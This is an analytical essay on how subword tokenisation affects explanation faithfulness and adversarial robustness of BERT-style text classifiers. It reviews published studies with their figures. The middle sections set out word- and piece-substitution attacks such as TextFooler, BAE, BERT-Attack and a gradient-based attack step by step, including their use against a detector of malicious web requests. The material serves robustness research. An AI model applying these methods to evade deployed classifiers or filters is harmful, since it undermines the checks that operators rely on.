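The new tokeniser closed about 70% of the gap between XLM-R and the French RoBERTa, even though the adapted model took its layers from XLM-R. This suggests that the tokeniser and its vectors make a difference.

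But the swap also changed the model's vectors and reduced its vocabulary from 250,000 pieces to 50,000. To isolate the effect of splitting, one could give XLM-R a French vocabulary that splits words as finely as its original one. Part of the gain could also come from the measure, since the top 10% of pieces may cover more whole words with the French tokeniser. Scoring all four models on whole words instead of pieces would test this.

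The random scores probably account for little of the gap. Randomly removing 10% of the pieces affects about 13% of English words with XLM-R's tokeniser and 11% with RoBERTa's, as estimated from the share of split words and the average number of pieces.

### Hindi and French in GPT-2

A study from March 2026 found that how finely a language is cut does not predict faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, on sentiment classification in six languages other than English. Their measure is close to sufficiency. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed or replaced the rest, and calculated how much of the prediction remained:

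score retention = [s(r) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction and ∅ is an empty input. They did the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than random has a win rate of about 50%.

They also measured token expansion, the number of tokens per character compared with English. The table gives win rates for attention when the other tokens are deleted:

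| Model | | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token expansion | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-2 | Win rate | 15.8% | 49.1% | 65.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | Token expansion | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | Win rate | 44.9% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| Mistral | Token expansion | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Mistral | Win rate | 53.5% | 65.6% | 53.1% | 60.2% |

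GPT-2's win rate in Hindi was 65% with attention and 66% with gradients, even though GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character in Hindi as in English. English has roughly four characters per token, so Hindi needs about two tokens per character. Llama 3.2's win rate rose with each increase in token expansion.

GPT-2's 15.8% in French is doubtful. Another test in the paper, also on French and with the top 20% of tokens, gives 49.0%. On French translations of English film reviews, the figure is 37.6%. Hindi is still ahead in each case, but the difference may be much smaller than in the headline figures.

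These results don't show that splitting has no effect, because each language has its own dataset and no model was tested with a second tokeniser. The random sets also consist of the same kind of tokens as the explanation, so a problem that affects both equally may not show up in the win rate. Basu and Chakraborty think that splitting can spread a word's score too thinly over its pieces, and call tokenisation one factor among several. The Hindi result does show that an explanation can beat random choices even when the pieces are far too small for a person to interpret.

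The audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compares words and pieces on the same classifiers rather than across different models. Comprehensiveness barely changed, so the choice of unit seems to have little effect for a given model, at least with English texts and a BPE tokeniser.

### What varies when the tokeniser doesn't

Explanations can differ a lot even when no word is split. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on artificial texts of 20 tokens each. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and a third put various punctuation marks in random order. BERT's tokeniser keeps all these common tokens whole. The labels were random, so the models had nothing to learn, and an unbiased explanation method should pick each position as the most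 important about equally often.

Kamp and colleagues measured position bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of picked positions and an even spread, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. They combined the results of ten copies of each model, each with different random starting weights. For BERT, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the dataset, while integrated gradients had 0.11 to 0.23. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same on the third, but it had more lexical bias, a preference for particular tokens, on all three. Copies of the same model also differed by more than chance would explain.

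The researchers then used real sentences about cause and effect. They joined three sentences that each contained a causal statement, or three that contained none, and put each set in all six possible orders. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. The explanations for BERT still favoured the last sentence slightly, especially when the text contained no causal statement. When a user sees a word highlighted near the end of a text, its position may therefore be partly responsible.

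Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases in the researchers' test on the artificial data. Both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. This makes sense because the output of a model that has learned nothing changes little whichever tokens one removes. The measures might do better on a classifier that works, but we can't tell from a score near zero which explanation is biased.

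Basu and Chakraborty's results for BERT also vary greatly with the task, even with the same tokeniser. On single sentences from film reviews, LIME had the highest sufficiency (higher is better) of four methods, at 0.617, and gradients had 0.394. On full film reviews, LIME fell to 0.182 and gradients had the highest score, at 0.519. Differences this large make it risky to attribute a gap between two models to tokenisation without holding the task and the method fixed.

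### Words or sentences?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people can't understand it. Two studies argue that the best unit for longer texts is bigger than a word.

Rychener and colleagues argue on computational grounds for basing explanations on sentences rather than words. The Wikipedia passages they used average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which gives about 34 ways to keep or remove sentences but about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ ways to keep or remove words. Twenty runs of the classifier could test 58% of the sentence combinations and almost none of the word combinations. Splitting words into pieces would make this worse, but at BERT's English fertility it would add only about 16 units per passage, a small increase compared with going from 5 sentences to 138 words.

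Their method first tries the copies with the fewest sentences missing, then fits a linear regression. It beat LIME on a benchmark that favours sentences.

They also point out that sentences provide context. When their classifier judged a film review to be negative, LIME highlighted "worst", while the sentence showed that the reviewer meant the worst villain. They still think words may be better for tweets and paragraphs for very long texts. They did not test any of this with human readers.

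Zafar and colleagues began with automatic tests. They trained two copies of each model with different starting weights and compared the top 25% of units (tokens or sentences) in their explanations. For BERT on film reviews, SHAP picked exactly the same sentences for both copies in 53% of cases, but never exactly the same tokens. They also compared a trained model with an untrained one, whose explanations should be different. In this test, the top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, while the top tokens had none in 8%. Across the 12 combinations of three datasets and four models, sentences did better than tokens in 8 on the first test and 10 on the second.

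Part of this advantage comes from having fewer units. If a review has eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences. Two pairs of sentences picked at random would not overlap 54% of the time, so zero overlap isn't strong evidence that a method can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. With 200 tokens, two random picks of 50 would almost always overlap.

Across ten runs on the same text, SHAP scores were also more stable for sentences than for tokens with every model and dataset, but only when SHAP removed whole sentences. When the researchers added up token scores to get sentence scores, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores. The same may be true of words and pieces, which would be another reason to group a word's pieces before running SHAP rather than afterwards.

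For the human test, Zafar and colleagues asked paid online workers to label texts. Some workers saw no highlighting, some saw highlighted tokens and others saw highlighted sentences. The highlighting came from a BERT model's explanations and covered about 10% of the text in both cases.

| Highlighting | Film reviews: accuracy | Wikipedia articles: accuracy | Film reviews: time | Wikipedia articles: time |
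|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,111 s | 2,292 s |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2,084 s | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,104 s | 2,047 s |

In the Wikipedia task, people decided whether an article was promotional. People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens in both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 and 0.10, with a threshold of 0.017). The accuracy results therefore don't support the paper's summary that sentences are "significantly more effective". There is clearer evidence that highlighting affected accuracy on film reviews, where people did best without any.

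Neither study compares whole words with pieces, so the argument for whole words has to be that they are easier to read. A score for a piece such as `##ecto` would probably be of little use to a reader.

### When pieces are better

Pieces can be useful when they match meaningful parts of a word. In "uninteresting" or "effortless", a prefix or suffix reverses the meaning, and a single score for the word can't show this. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, studied 2,089 English words of this kind. BERT's tokeniser made the negative prefix or suffix a separate piece in only 51.6% of them. In most of the others, it was part of a longer piece, possibly the whole word.

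This did little harm to the models' understanding. After fine-tuning on 80% of a list of negated and ordinary words, BERT correctly identified 94.0% of the negated words in the rest. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT with a different tokeniser, separates the negative part in 73.7% of the words but scored 93.3%. A model can evidently learn that a word is negative without a separate piece for the negation, in which case no piece score could show it.

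Truong and colleagues also tried adding hyphens, as in "un-intended", which almost always isolates the prefix. Llama 2 then recognised 95.6% of the negated words, up from 76.7%, and GPT-4 recognised 91.6%, up from 89.0%. But the paper gives no results for ordinary words with hyphens added, so the models may have learned to treat the hyphen itself as a sign of negation.

To see what individual pieces contribute, the researchers computed integrated gradients for Flan-T5, a large language model, as it judged whether words were positive or negative. In their examples, negative prefixes and suffixes had high scores and turned positive or neutral roots negative. But they found no clear pattern when the model judged whether a word contained a negation. In Turkish, Altinok's heatmaps of piece scores also show strong weights on negative suffixes, while the stems carry the general meaning. Both sets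 of results come from selected examples, so we can't tell how often piece scores are this clear.

Pieces can also mislead readers. Flan-T5's tokeniser splits "unidirectional" so that the first piece is `un`, which doesn't mean "not" in this word. On 330 words with this kind of false prefix or suffix, the model still gave the right answer 95.8% of the time. But a reader who saw `un` highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model had found a negation.

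For most readers, I would show one score per word and let them expand a word to see the scores of its pieces. Expanding a word is most useful when its pieces have scores with opposite signs, as in the "lossless" example. Piece scores are easiest to interpret when the pieces are real prefixes, stems and suffixes, which readers can check by looking at them.

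## What does it mean to attack one word?

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text, one at a time, until a classifier assigns the wrong label, and it often has to change several. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, analysed 6,503 successful attacks on three classifiers, one of them a BERT model. Their figures imply that about 36% of these attacks changed only one word. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, limited an attack to one word and reduced an older, non-BERT classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences from 78.8% to 49.9%. Changing one word is therefore enough to change the label of many texts, but probably not of most.

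Formally, an adversarial example X′ of a text X must get a different label from the classifier F, F(X′) ≠ F(X), and its similarity to the original, Sim(X′, X), must be at least some threshold ε. Xu and colleagues add that X′ should read naturally and have the same correct label as X. Without that last condition, attacks would be trivial, since anyone can turn a positive review into a negative one by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

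### Rank, replace, stop

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which many later attacks imitate. The attacker sees only the classifier's output scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each word by leave-one-out with deletion, using the correct label's score. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this total, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
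2. For the highest-ranked word, find the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, and drop any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
3. Keep only substitutes with the same part of speech. Put each one into the text, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a vector, gives the new text too low a similarity score.
4. Run the classifier on the versions that remain. If any of them gets a wrong label, output the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most, and move on to the next word.

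*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes step 1 as removing the word or replacing it with a placeholder, although this choice can change the order in which words are attacked.

These are TextFooler's results against BERT. The last column multiplies the average length by the share of words changed, so it is approximate.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of words changed | Words changed |
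|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 |

The ranking matters a great deal here. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, accuracy on the film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%.

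### Substitutes from BERT

TextFooler's table lists the same synonyms for a word in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym of "poor" could be "broke", which doesn't fit. BAE instead puts a [MASK] in place of the word, or next to it, and uses a pre-trained BERT to predict what could go there. These predictions fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore also filters them by USE similarity and, for replacements, by part of speech.

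*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word in place when it uses BERT to find substitutes. If "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favours "cat" over "dog", but if it is visible, BERT's predictions tend to stay closer to it. The attack takes the K most likely pieces at every position and removes antonyms when the task is sentiment classification. In the paper's comparison on Yelp, the attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%.

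They also tested the ranking, using MNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to e-SNLI. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack began with the most important words, and to 27.2% when it began with the least important. Evidently, an attack can succeed by changing words that its own ranking puts last. If changing a word flips the label, this is therefore weak evidence that the original word had decided it, because the new word may have caused the flip.

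### Where pieces enter BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack selects words but gets its substitutes from a model that predicts pieces. The importance score replaces a whole word with one [MASK], even if the word has several pieces. (Li and colleagues call BERT's tokeniser BPE, but it is WordPiece.)

An unsplit word is simple to replace because each suggestion is a single piece. For a word of t pieces, BERT gives K suggestions at each of t positions, so there are Kᵗ combinations. With K = 50, a two-piece word has 2,500 combinations and a three-piece word has 125,000. The attack uses BERT to score how natural each combination is, keeps the best K, and tries only those on the classifier. This keeps the number of classifier runs manageable, but scoring all the combinations could take very long.

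In practice, attacking split words on IMDB raised the average time per text only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds. Scoring 125,000 combinations with BERT would normally take far longer than the extra 1.8 seconds, so the program probably cut the list short or rarely reached words with that many combinations.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack without touching any split words:

| Dataset | Split words | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | USE similarity |
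|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | attacked | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| Yelp | skipped | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.74 |
| MNLI, first sentence | attacked | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.68 |
| MNLI, first sentence | skipped | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0.63 |

Most of the attack's strength comes from words that WordPiece keeps whole. Skipping split words made the attack slightly weaker and forced it to change more of the text, but on Yelp it still removed 88.5 of the 95.6 points of accuracy, compared with 90.5 when it could change every word.

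Pieces also matter in TextFooler attacks, although TextFooler itself works only with whole words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while their substitutes occurred a median of 18 times. For BERT-Attack, the medians were 585 and 344. WordPiece usually splits rare words, so a TextFooler swap probably often turns one piece into several, while BERT-Attack swaps one piece for one piece, yet both swaps count as one changed word.

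### Searching over pieces

The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) does not use words as units. It searches over all token positions at once using gradients, so it needs access to the classifier's weights.

A gradient can't show directly how to replace one piece with another, since there is nothing halfway between two pieces. The attack therefore starts with a table Θ that has a row for each piece of the text and a column for each piece in the vocabulary. For a text of 14 pieces and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is 420,000 numbers. The softmax of row i gives the probabilities πᵢ of putting each vocabulary piece j at position i. The classifier receives a weighted average of the pieces' vectors:

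e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j)

This average changes smoothly with Θ, so gradients work. Random noise, in a technique known as Gumbel-softmax, pushes each average towards a single piece. Each row starts with most of its weight on the original piece, which has a probability of about 84% or 99% for a vocabulary of this size, depending on the setting. The attack then adjusts Θ in 100 steps to reduce

margin loss + λ₁ × (unnaturalness of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original)

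The margin loss falls as the correct label's lead over the other labels shrinks. The attack measures unnaturalness with a language model and similarity by comparing the pieces' vectors in context. Finally, it draws up to 100 piece sequences from the probabilities and stops at the first one that the classifier mislabels. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp.

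Replacing one piece with another can change the number of words, even though the number of pieces stays fixed. If `##ness` replaces `audio` in "lossless audio", the text becomes "losslessness", one word instead of two. Guo and colleagues report cases from an attack on GPT-2 that omitted the language-model term, including one in which "on Tuesday" became "onTue".

### Piece sequences that no text produces

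Most classifiers in use accept text and tokenise it themselves. An attacker who has found a sequence of pieces must therefore submit it as text, which the tokeniser may split differently. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, `hu` and `##g` spell "hug", but the vocabulary also contains `hug`, so WordPiece tokenises the text as that single piece. If the classifier makes a mistake on [`hu`, `##g`] but not on [`hug`], no text input can trigger the mistake.

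The longer the word, the more such sequences there are. Five sequences spell "hugs" with this vocabulary:

- `hug`, `##s`
- `hu`, `##gs`
- `hu`, `##g`, `##s`
- `h`, `##u`, `##gs`
- `h`, `##u`, `##g`, `##s`

WordPiece produces only one token sequence for a given text, so a sequence z can reach the classifier as text only if tokenising the text it spells gives z again. A plain piece that forms a whole pre-token passes this test, because WordPiece takes the longest match and no match can be longer than the pre-token. One-piece substitutes therefore pass, but BERT-Attack's combinations for split words may fail. Several of the 125,000 combinations may also spell the same word, so the attack may have fewer than Kᵗ different words to try.

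Guo and colleagues ran into this problem with "juicy". Their attack produced the pieces `jui` and `cy`, but the tokeniser split the resulting word into `juic` and `y`. They found that about 2% of pieces changed and called the problem rare, but an AG News text averages 43 words, so at that rate nearly one piece per text would change. The changes did little harm to the attack. The texts still fooled the classifier, and Guo and colleagues report accuracies only for text they had tokenised again. A paper that skips this step measures an attack on piece numbers, which works only if the attacker can submit those numbers directly.

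### What share of the text changed?

Papers usually report the perturbation rate, the share of units in a text that an attack has changed. One changed word is 20% of the five whitespace words in "The state-of-the-art camera isn't disappointing." but 7% of its 14 pre-tokens. The unit also affects how many changes a limit on this rate allows. Hauser and colleagues ran BERT-Attack with a limit of 40%, which would allow two changes in this sentence if the units are whitespace words and five if they are pre-tokens.

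A real example comes from Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. They compared BAE with their own attack, GAversary, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most successful ones. On one film-review sentence, BAE changed two words and GAversary changed four. The dataset puts spaces around punctuation, and the sentence contains "real-life" and "low-budget", so there are at least three ways to count its length:

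| Unit | Length | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words between spaces, without punctuation marks | 27 | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Everything between spaces | 30 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| BERT's pre-tokens | 34 | 5.9% | 11.8% |

GAversary changed twice as much as BAE by any count, so a comparison within one paper is fairly safe. Papers that count words differently could report rates of 7.4% and 5.9% for the same attack on the same sentence. In ordinary English the difference is about this size, which is too small to explain a gap like the one between 4.1% and 12.8% on Yelp. It would be larger in texts with many hyphens, contractions or split words.

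Papers also count changes differently. Singh and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ. This doesn't work for insertions, because one new word at the start would shift every later word. Garg and Ramakrishnan add up insertions and replacements and divide by the original length. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of token positions an attack may change, and Xu and colleagues limit the number of words, to between one and seven.

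A low rate of changed words may only mean that the texts are long. In Fazla and colleagues' data, the attack changed 4.8% of the words in news articles of 1,972 words, or about 95 words per article. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that a rate of 50% on TREC, a set of short questions, is only three or four words. Reporting the number of changed words next to the rate would make both cases clear.

### One attack, several results

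The limits on meaning affect the results far more than the unit does. Each pair of rows here shows the same attack on BERT with the same dataset:

| Attack and dataset | Reported by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film-review sentences | Jin and colleagues | 86.0% | 11.5% | 0.65 |
| TextFooler, film-review sentences | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 85.3% | 30.7% | 0.90 |
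| BAE, AG News | Guo and colleagues | 95.1% | 13.0% | 0.75 |
| BAE, AG News | Singh and colleagues | 95.1% | 81.6% | 0.93 |

In both pairs, the attack that kept the text more similar was much weaker. Guo's and Singh's teams both took their BERT classifiers from TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks. According to Hauser and colleagues, TextAttack's version of BAE requires a similarity of at least 0.936, so the run that averaged 0.75 probably used a looser limit. The BERT-Attack results in Guo and colleagues' comparison match Li and colleagues' figures exactly, including the number of classifier runs, even though the classifiers had different accuracies before the attack. Guo and colleagues probably copied the results instead of running the attack again.

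TextFooler's similarity limit compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not with the original, so the text can move a little further from the original with every change. TextAttack's minimum cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 28.6 degrees between two vectors. Two such steps in the same direction would lower the similarity to the original to 0.54, and three would lower it to 0.07. Hauser and colleagues found that the limit had almost no effect on AG News, where TextFooler fooled BERT on 89% of texts without it and 85% with it. When they compared every version with the original instead, the success rate fell to 25%.

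Running all the attacks on one classifier avoids some of these problems. Hou and colleagues did this on SST-2 and measured success rates of 82.8% for TextFooler, 86.4% for BERT-Attack, 86.6% for BAE and 85.7% for the attack of Guo and colleagues. These differences are small compared with those in the table.

These attacks are now five to seven years old, but researchers still use them as the standard test. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests its method for detecting attacked texts on BAE, on TextFooler and a stricter version of it, and on PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) gives the practical reason that TextAttack offers little beyond methods from 2021. Newer attacks are stronger, but some also change more of the text. GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE, but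 it changed 20.7% of the words, while BAE changed 13.7%.

### Do the attacks keep the meaning?

Hauser and colleagues argue that most successful attacks don't count as adversarial examples, because they change what the text means. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on AG News and Yelp, and showed 100 substitutions from each attack to ten online workers. The workers saw the changed word highlighted in a short stretch of text, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of the substitutions from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE.

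An attack usually makes several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every one of them is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, with q = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over the attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's would be valid.

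This is an estimate from single substitutions, as nobody rated the complete texts. The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, since a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept them all. But acceptable substitutions could cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. Even in the extreme case, where all texts have the same number of substitutions and each text's substitutions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, only 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, six times the estimate.

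The attackers' own evaluations look much better. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and the attacked text the same label in 92% of film-review sentences, and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. (That attack was on an older classifier, not BERT.) Other researchers measured how often people could still find the correct label:

| Attack | Texts | Original | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
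| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | MNLI | 90% | 70% |
| BAE, replacing words | three sentiment datasets | 90–96% | 84–85% |
| TextFooler | the same three datasets | 90–96% | 79–83% |

One side asked whether an attack preserves the label, and the other asked whether it preserves the meaning. In one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Many people would still guess that the review is positive, but hardly anyone would say it means the same thing. Text length also matters, because a judge who reads all 215 words of an average IMDB review may not notice the nine or so that BERT-Attack changes. Hauser and colleagues think this is why earlier ratings were so high.

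If a substitution changes a sentiment classifier's prediction but not the correct label, the model has made a mistake. This does not show that the model is sensitive to synonyms, which is how papers usually describe these attacks. There is also evidence that some substitutes suggest the other label. On Yelp, 75% of the words that BERT-Attack replaced were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, but only 36% of the substitutes were.

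A recent human evaluation supports the critics. BeamAttack, by Fazla and colleagues, takes substitutes from RoBERTa, can also delete words, and explores several altered texts in parallel. It fooled a BERT classifier on 80% to 100% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 44% to 96% for BERT-Attack. But when judges read a sample of its altered texts, they found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all the texts in the sample came from attacks on a RoBERTa model already trained against attacks, which may require more drastic changes. All came from one fact-checking dataset, where the attacks on this model had scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

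Automatic scores are even less informative outside ordinary language. *WADBERT* (2026) applies these attacks to a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. The texts BERT-Attack produced had USE similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on the two datasets, but the paper notes that such scores don't guarantee that a request is valid or still harmful.

### Training against the attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. In two experiments it raised accuracy under attack, but the models still got most attacked texts wrong. Li and colleagues used it on MNLI, where accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1% and accuracy on normal text fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change 10.5% of the words instead of 8.8%. On film-review sentences, Jin and colleagues raised accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7%.

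The protection gained by training on one attack's examples may not carry over to other attacks. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT with TextFooler's examples, TextFooler's success rate fell from 82.8% to 43.6%, but BERT-Attack's fell only from 86.4% to 76.4%, and BAE's from 86.6% to 77.5%.

Hauser and colleagues used a cheaper method with two steps. During training, they replaced up to 40% of the words in each text with others from the table of synonym vectors, choosing important words and favouring loose synonyms, and added the results to the training data. At test time, they made eight copies of each text, randomly replaced 40% of the words in each copy (leaving out very common ones), and added up the classifier's scores. These are the success rates on AG News:

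| Attack | Normal BERT | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| PWWS, limited | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| BERT-Attack, limited | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |

On Yelp, all three attacks also ended below 5%. Accuracy on normal text fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

"Limited" means that Hauser and colleagues had already restricted the attack to substitutes with a word similarity of at least 0.5, as in TextFooler. On AG News, this restriction alone reduced BERT-Attack's success from 79.4% to 20.7%, a larger drop than the defence achieved. Hauser and colleagues also ran the attacks against the classifier without the second step, then applied that step to the finished texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could keep changing words until the combined score flipped. Hauser and colleagues expect this to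 be hard because the random replacements make it difficult to tell which words matter, but they didn't test it.

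## Why can one changed character alter a whole word?

A typing error usually changes one character, and readers often don't notice it. But it can make WordPiece replace one familiar piece with several unrelated ones. The classifier receives only the ID numbers of those pieces, which don't encode letters, so nothing in its input directly shows that "inspird" looks like "inspire".

### Distance in characters and distance in pieces

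The usual measure of how far apart two strings are is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It also works on lists of pieces. The table compares the two distances for six misspellings whose splits researchers have published:

| Intended | Typed | Pieces before | Pieces after | Distance in characters | Distance in pieces |
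|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robustness | robustnesss | `robust` `##ness` | `robust` `##ness` `##s` | 1 | 1 |
| and | abd | `and` | `abd` | 1 | 1 |
| rather | rathee | `rather` | `rat` `##hee` | 1 | 2 |
| nature | natuee | `nature` | `nat` `##ue` `##e` | 1 | 3 |
| inspire | inspird | `inspire` | `ins` `##pi` `##rd` | 1 | 3 |
| boston | bosfon | `boston` | `bo` `##sf` `##on` | 1 | 3 |

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the splits of "robustnesss" and "inspird", and *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives the split of "bosfon". The "inspire" row assumes that BERT's vocabulary contains the correct word as a single token.

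The other three come from a sentence in Kumar, Makhija and Gupta's *Noisy Text Data* (2020). The original is "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". They changed four of its 88 characters, turning "its", "and", "rather" and "nature" into "8ts", "abd", "rathee" and "natuee". This changed about 5% of the characters but 33% of the words. The altered sentence has 17 pieces instead of 13, and eight of the 17, or 47%, are new.

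WordPiece splits "inspird" because it takes the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start of the word. It tries `inspird`, `inspir`, `inspi`, `insp` and `ins`, and only `ins` is in the vocabulary. The error is in the final letter, but the first six letters can't stay together because the vocabulary has no piece `inspir`.

A toy vocabulary from Song and colleagues shows how much can depend on the last letter. It contains `a`, `abcdx`, `##b`, `##c`, `##cdy` and `##dz`, and it gives these results:

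- "abcdx" stays whole as `abcdx`.
- "abcdy" becomes `a`, `##b`, `##cdy`.
- "abcdz" becomes `a`, `##b`, `##c`, `##dz`.
- "abcd" becomes [UNK], because no piece matches the final d.

Each of the last three strings is one edit away from "abcdx".

Pieces that end before an error usually stay the same, because WordPiece finds the same matches in the unchanged text unless the error creates a longer match that runs across it. An error late in a word that is already split into several pieces therefore usually leaves the first pieces intact. But a common word is usually a single piece, so an error anywhere inside it removes the whole piece. This makes common words especially vulnerable, even though BERT saw them most often in training.

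Another way to compare two splits is Jaccard overlap, the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces across the two. It is 2/3 for "robustness" and "robustnesss", and 0 for the other five pairs. *SuTRA* (2026) measured this overlap on 10,000 words in each of three Indian languages, with artificial typos and changed endings. With a BPE tokeniser, the average was 0.39 in Hindi, 0.32 in Gujarati and 0.31 in Marathi. These figures don't apply directly to WordPiece, but they suggest that small edits often change a word's split a lot with subword tokenisers.

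Neither measure captures meaning. "Week" and "weak" are one piece apart, but confusing them can change the answer to a question. Two unrelated words that both become [UNK] are zero pieces apart, however different their spelling.

### Meaningful pieces, fragments and [UNK]

Some misspellings still give a meaningful split. In "robustnesss", the stem and suffix stay intact, followed by a stray `##s`. WordPiece helps here by choosing the longest match at each step. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenisers. Multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokeniser split the old spelling "capitall" into `capital` and `##l`, while most of the others split it into `capit` and `all`.

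Other misspellings leave only fragments, such as the three pieces of "inspird". Fragments can also mislead, because some are words themselves. "Rathee" begins with the piece "rat", and Kumar and colleagues point out that "nat" can mean a supporter of national independence. A misplaced space can have the same effect on two words at once. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "number of days". If the space is misplaced, multilingual BERT's tokeniser produces `gün`, `##s`, `ay` and `##ısı`, and "ay" means "moon".

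Fragments preserve the spelling, so a model can learn what a misspelling's sequence of pieces means if it appears often enough in the training data. Replacing a word with [UNK] removes everything about it except its position. English misspellings rarely become [UNK], but even a correctly spelled word in another language can. Altıntaş and colleagues report that "ineğin", Turkish for "the cow's", becomes [UNK] in multilingual BERT, while the misspelling "inekin" becomes `in` and `##ekin`.

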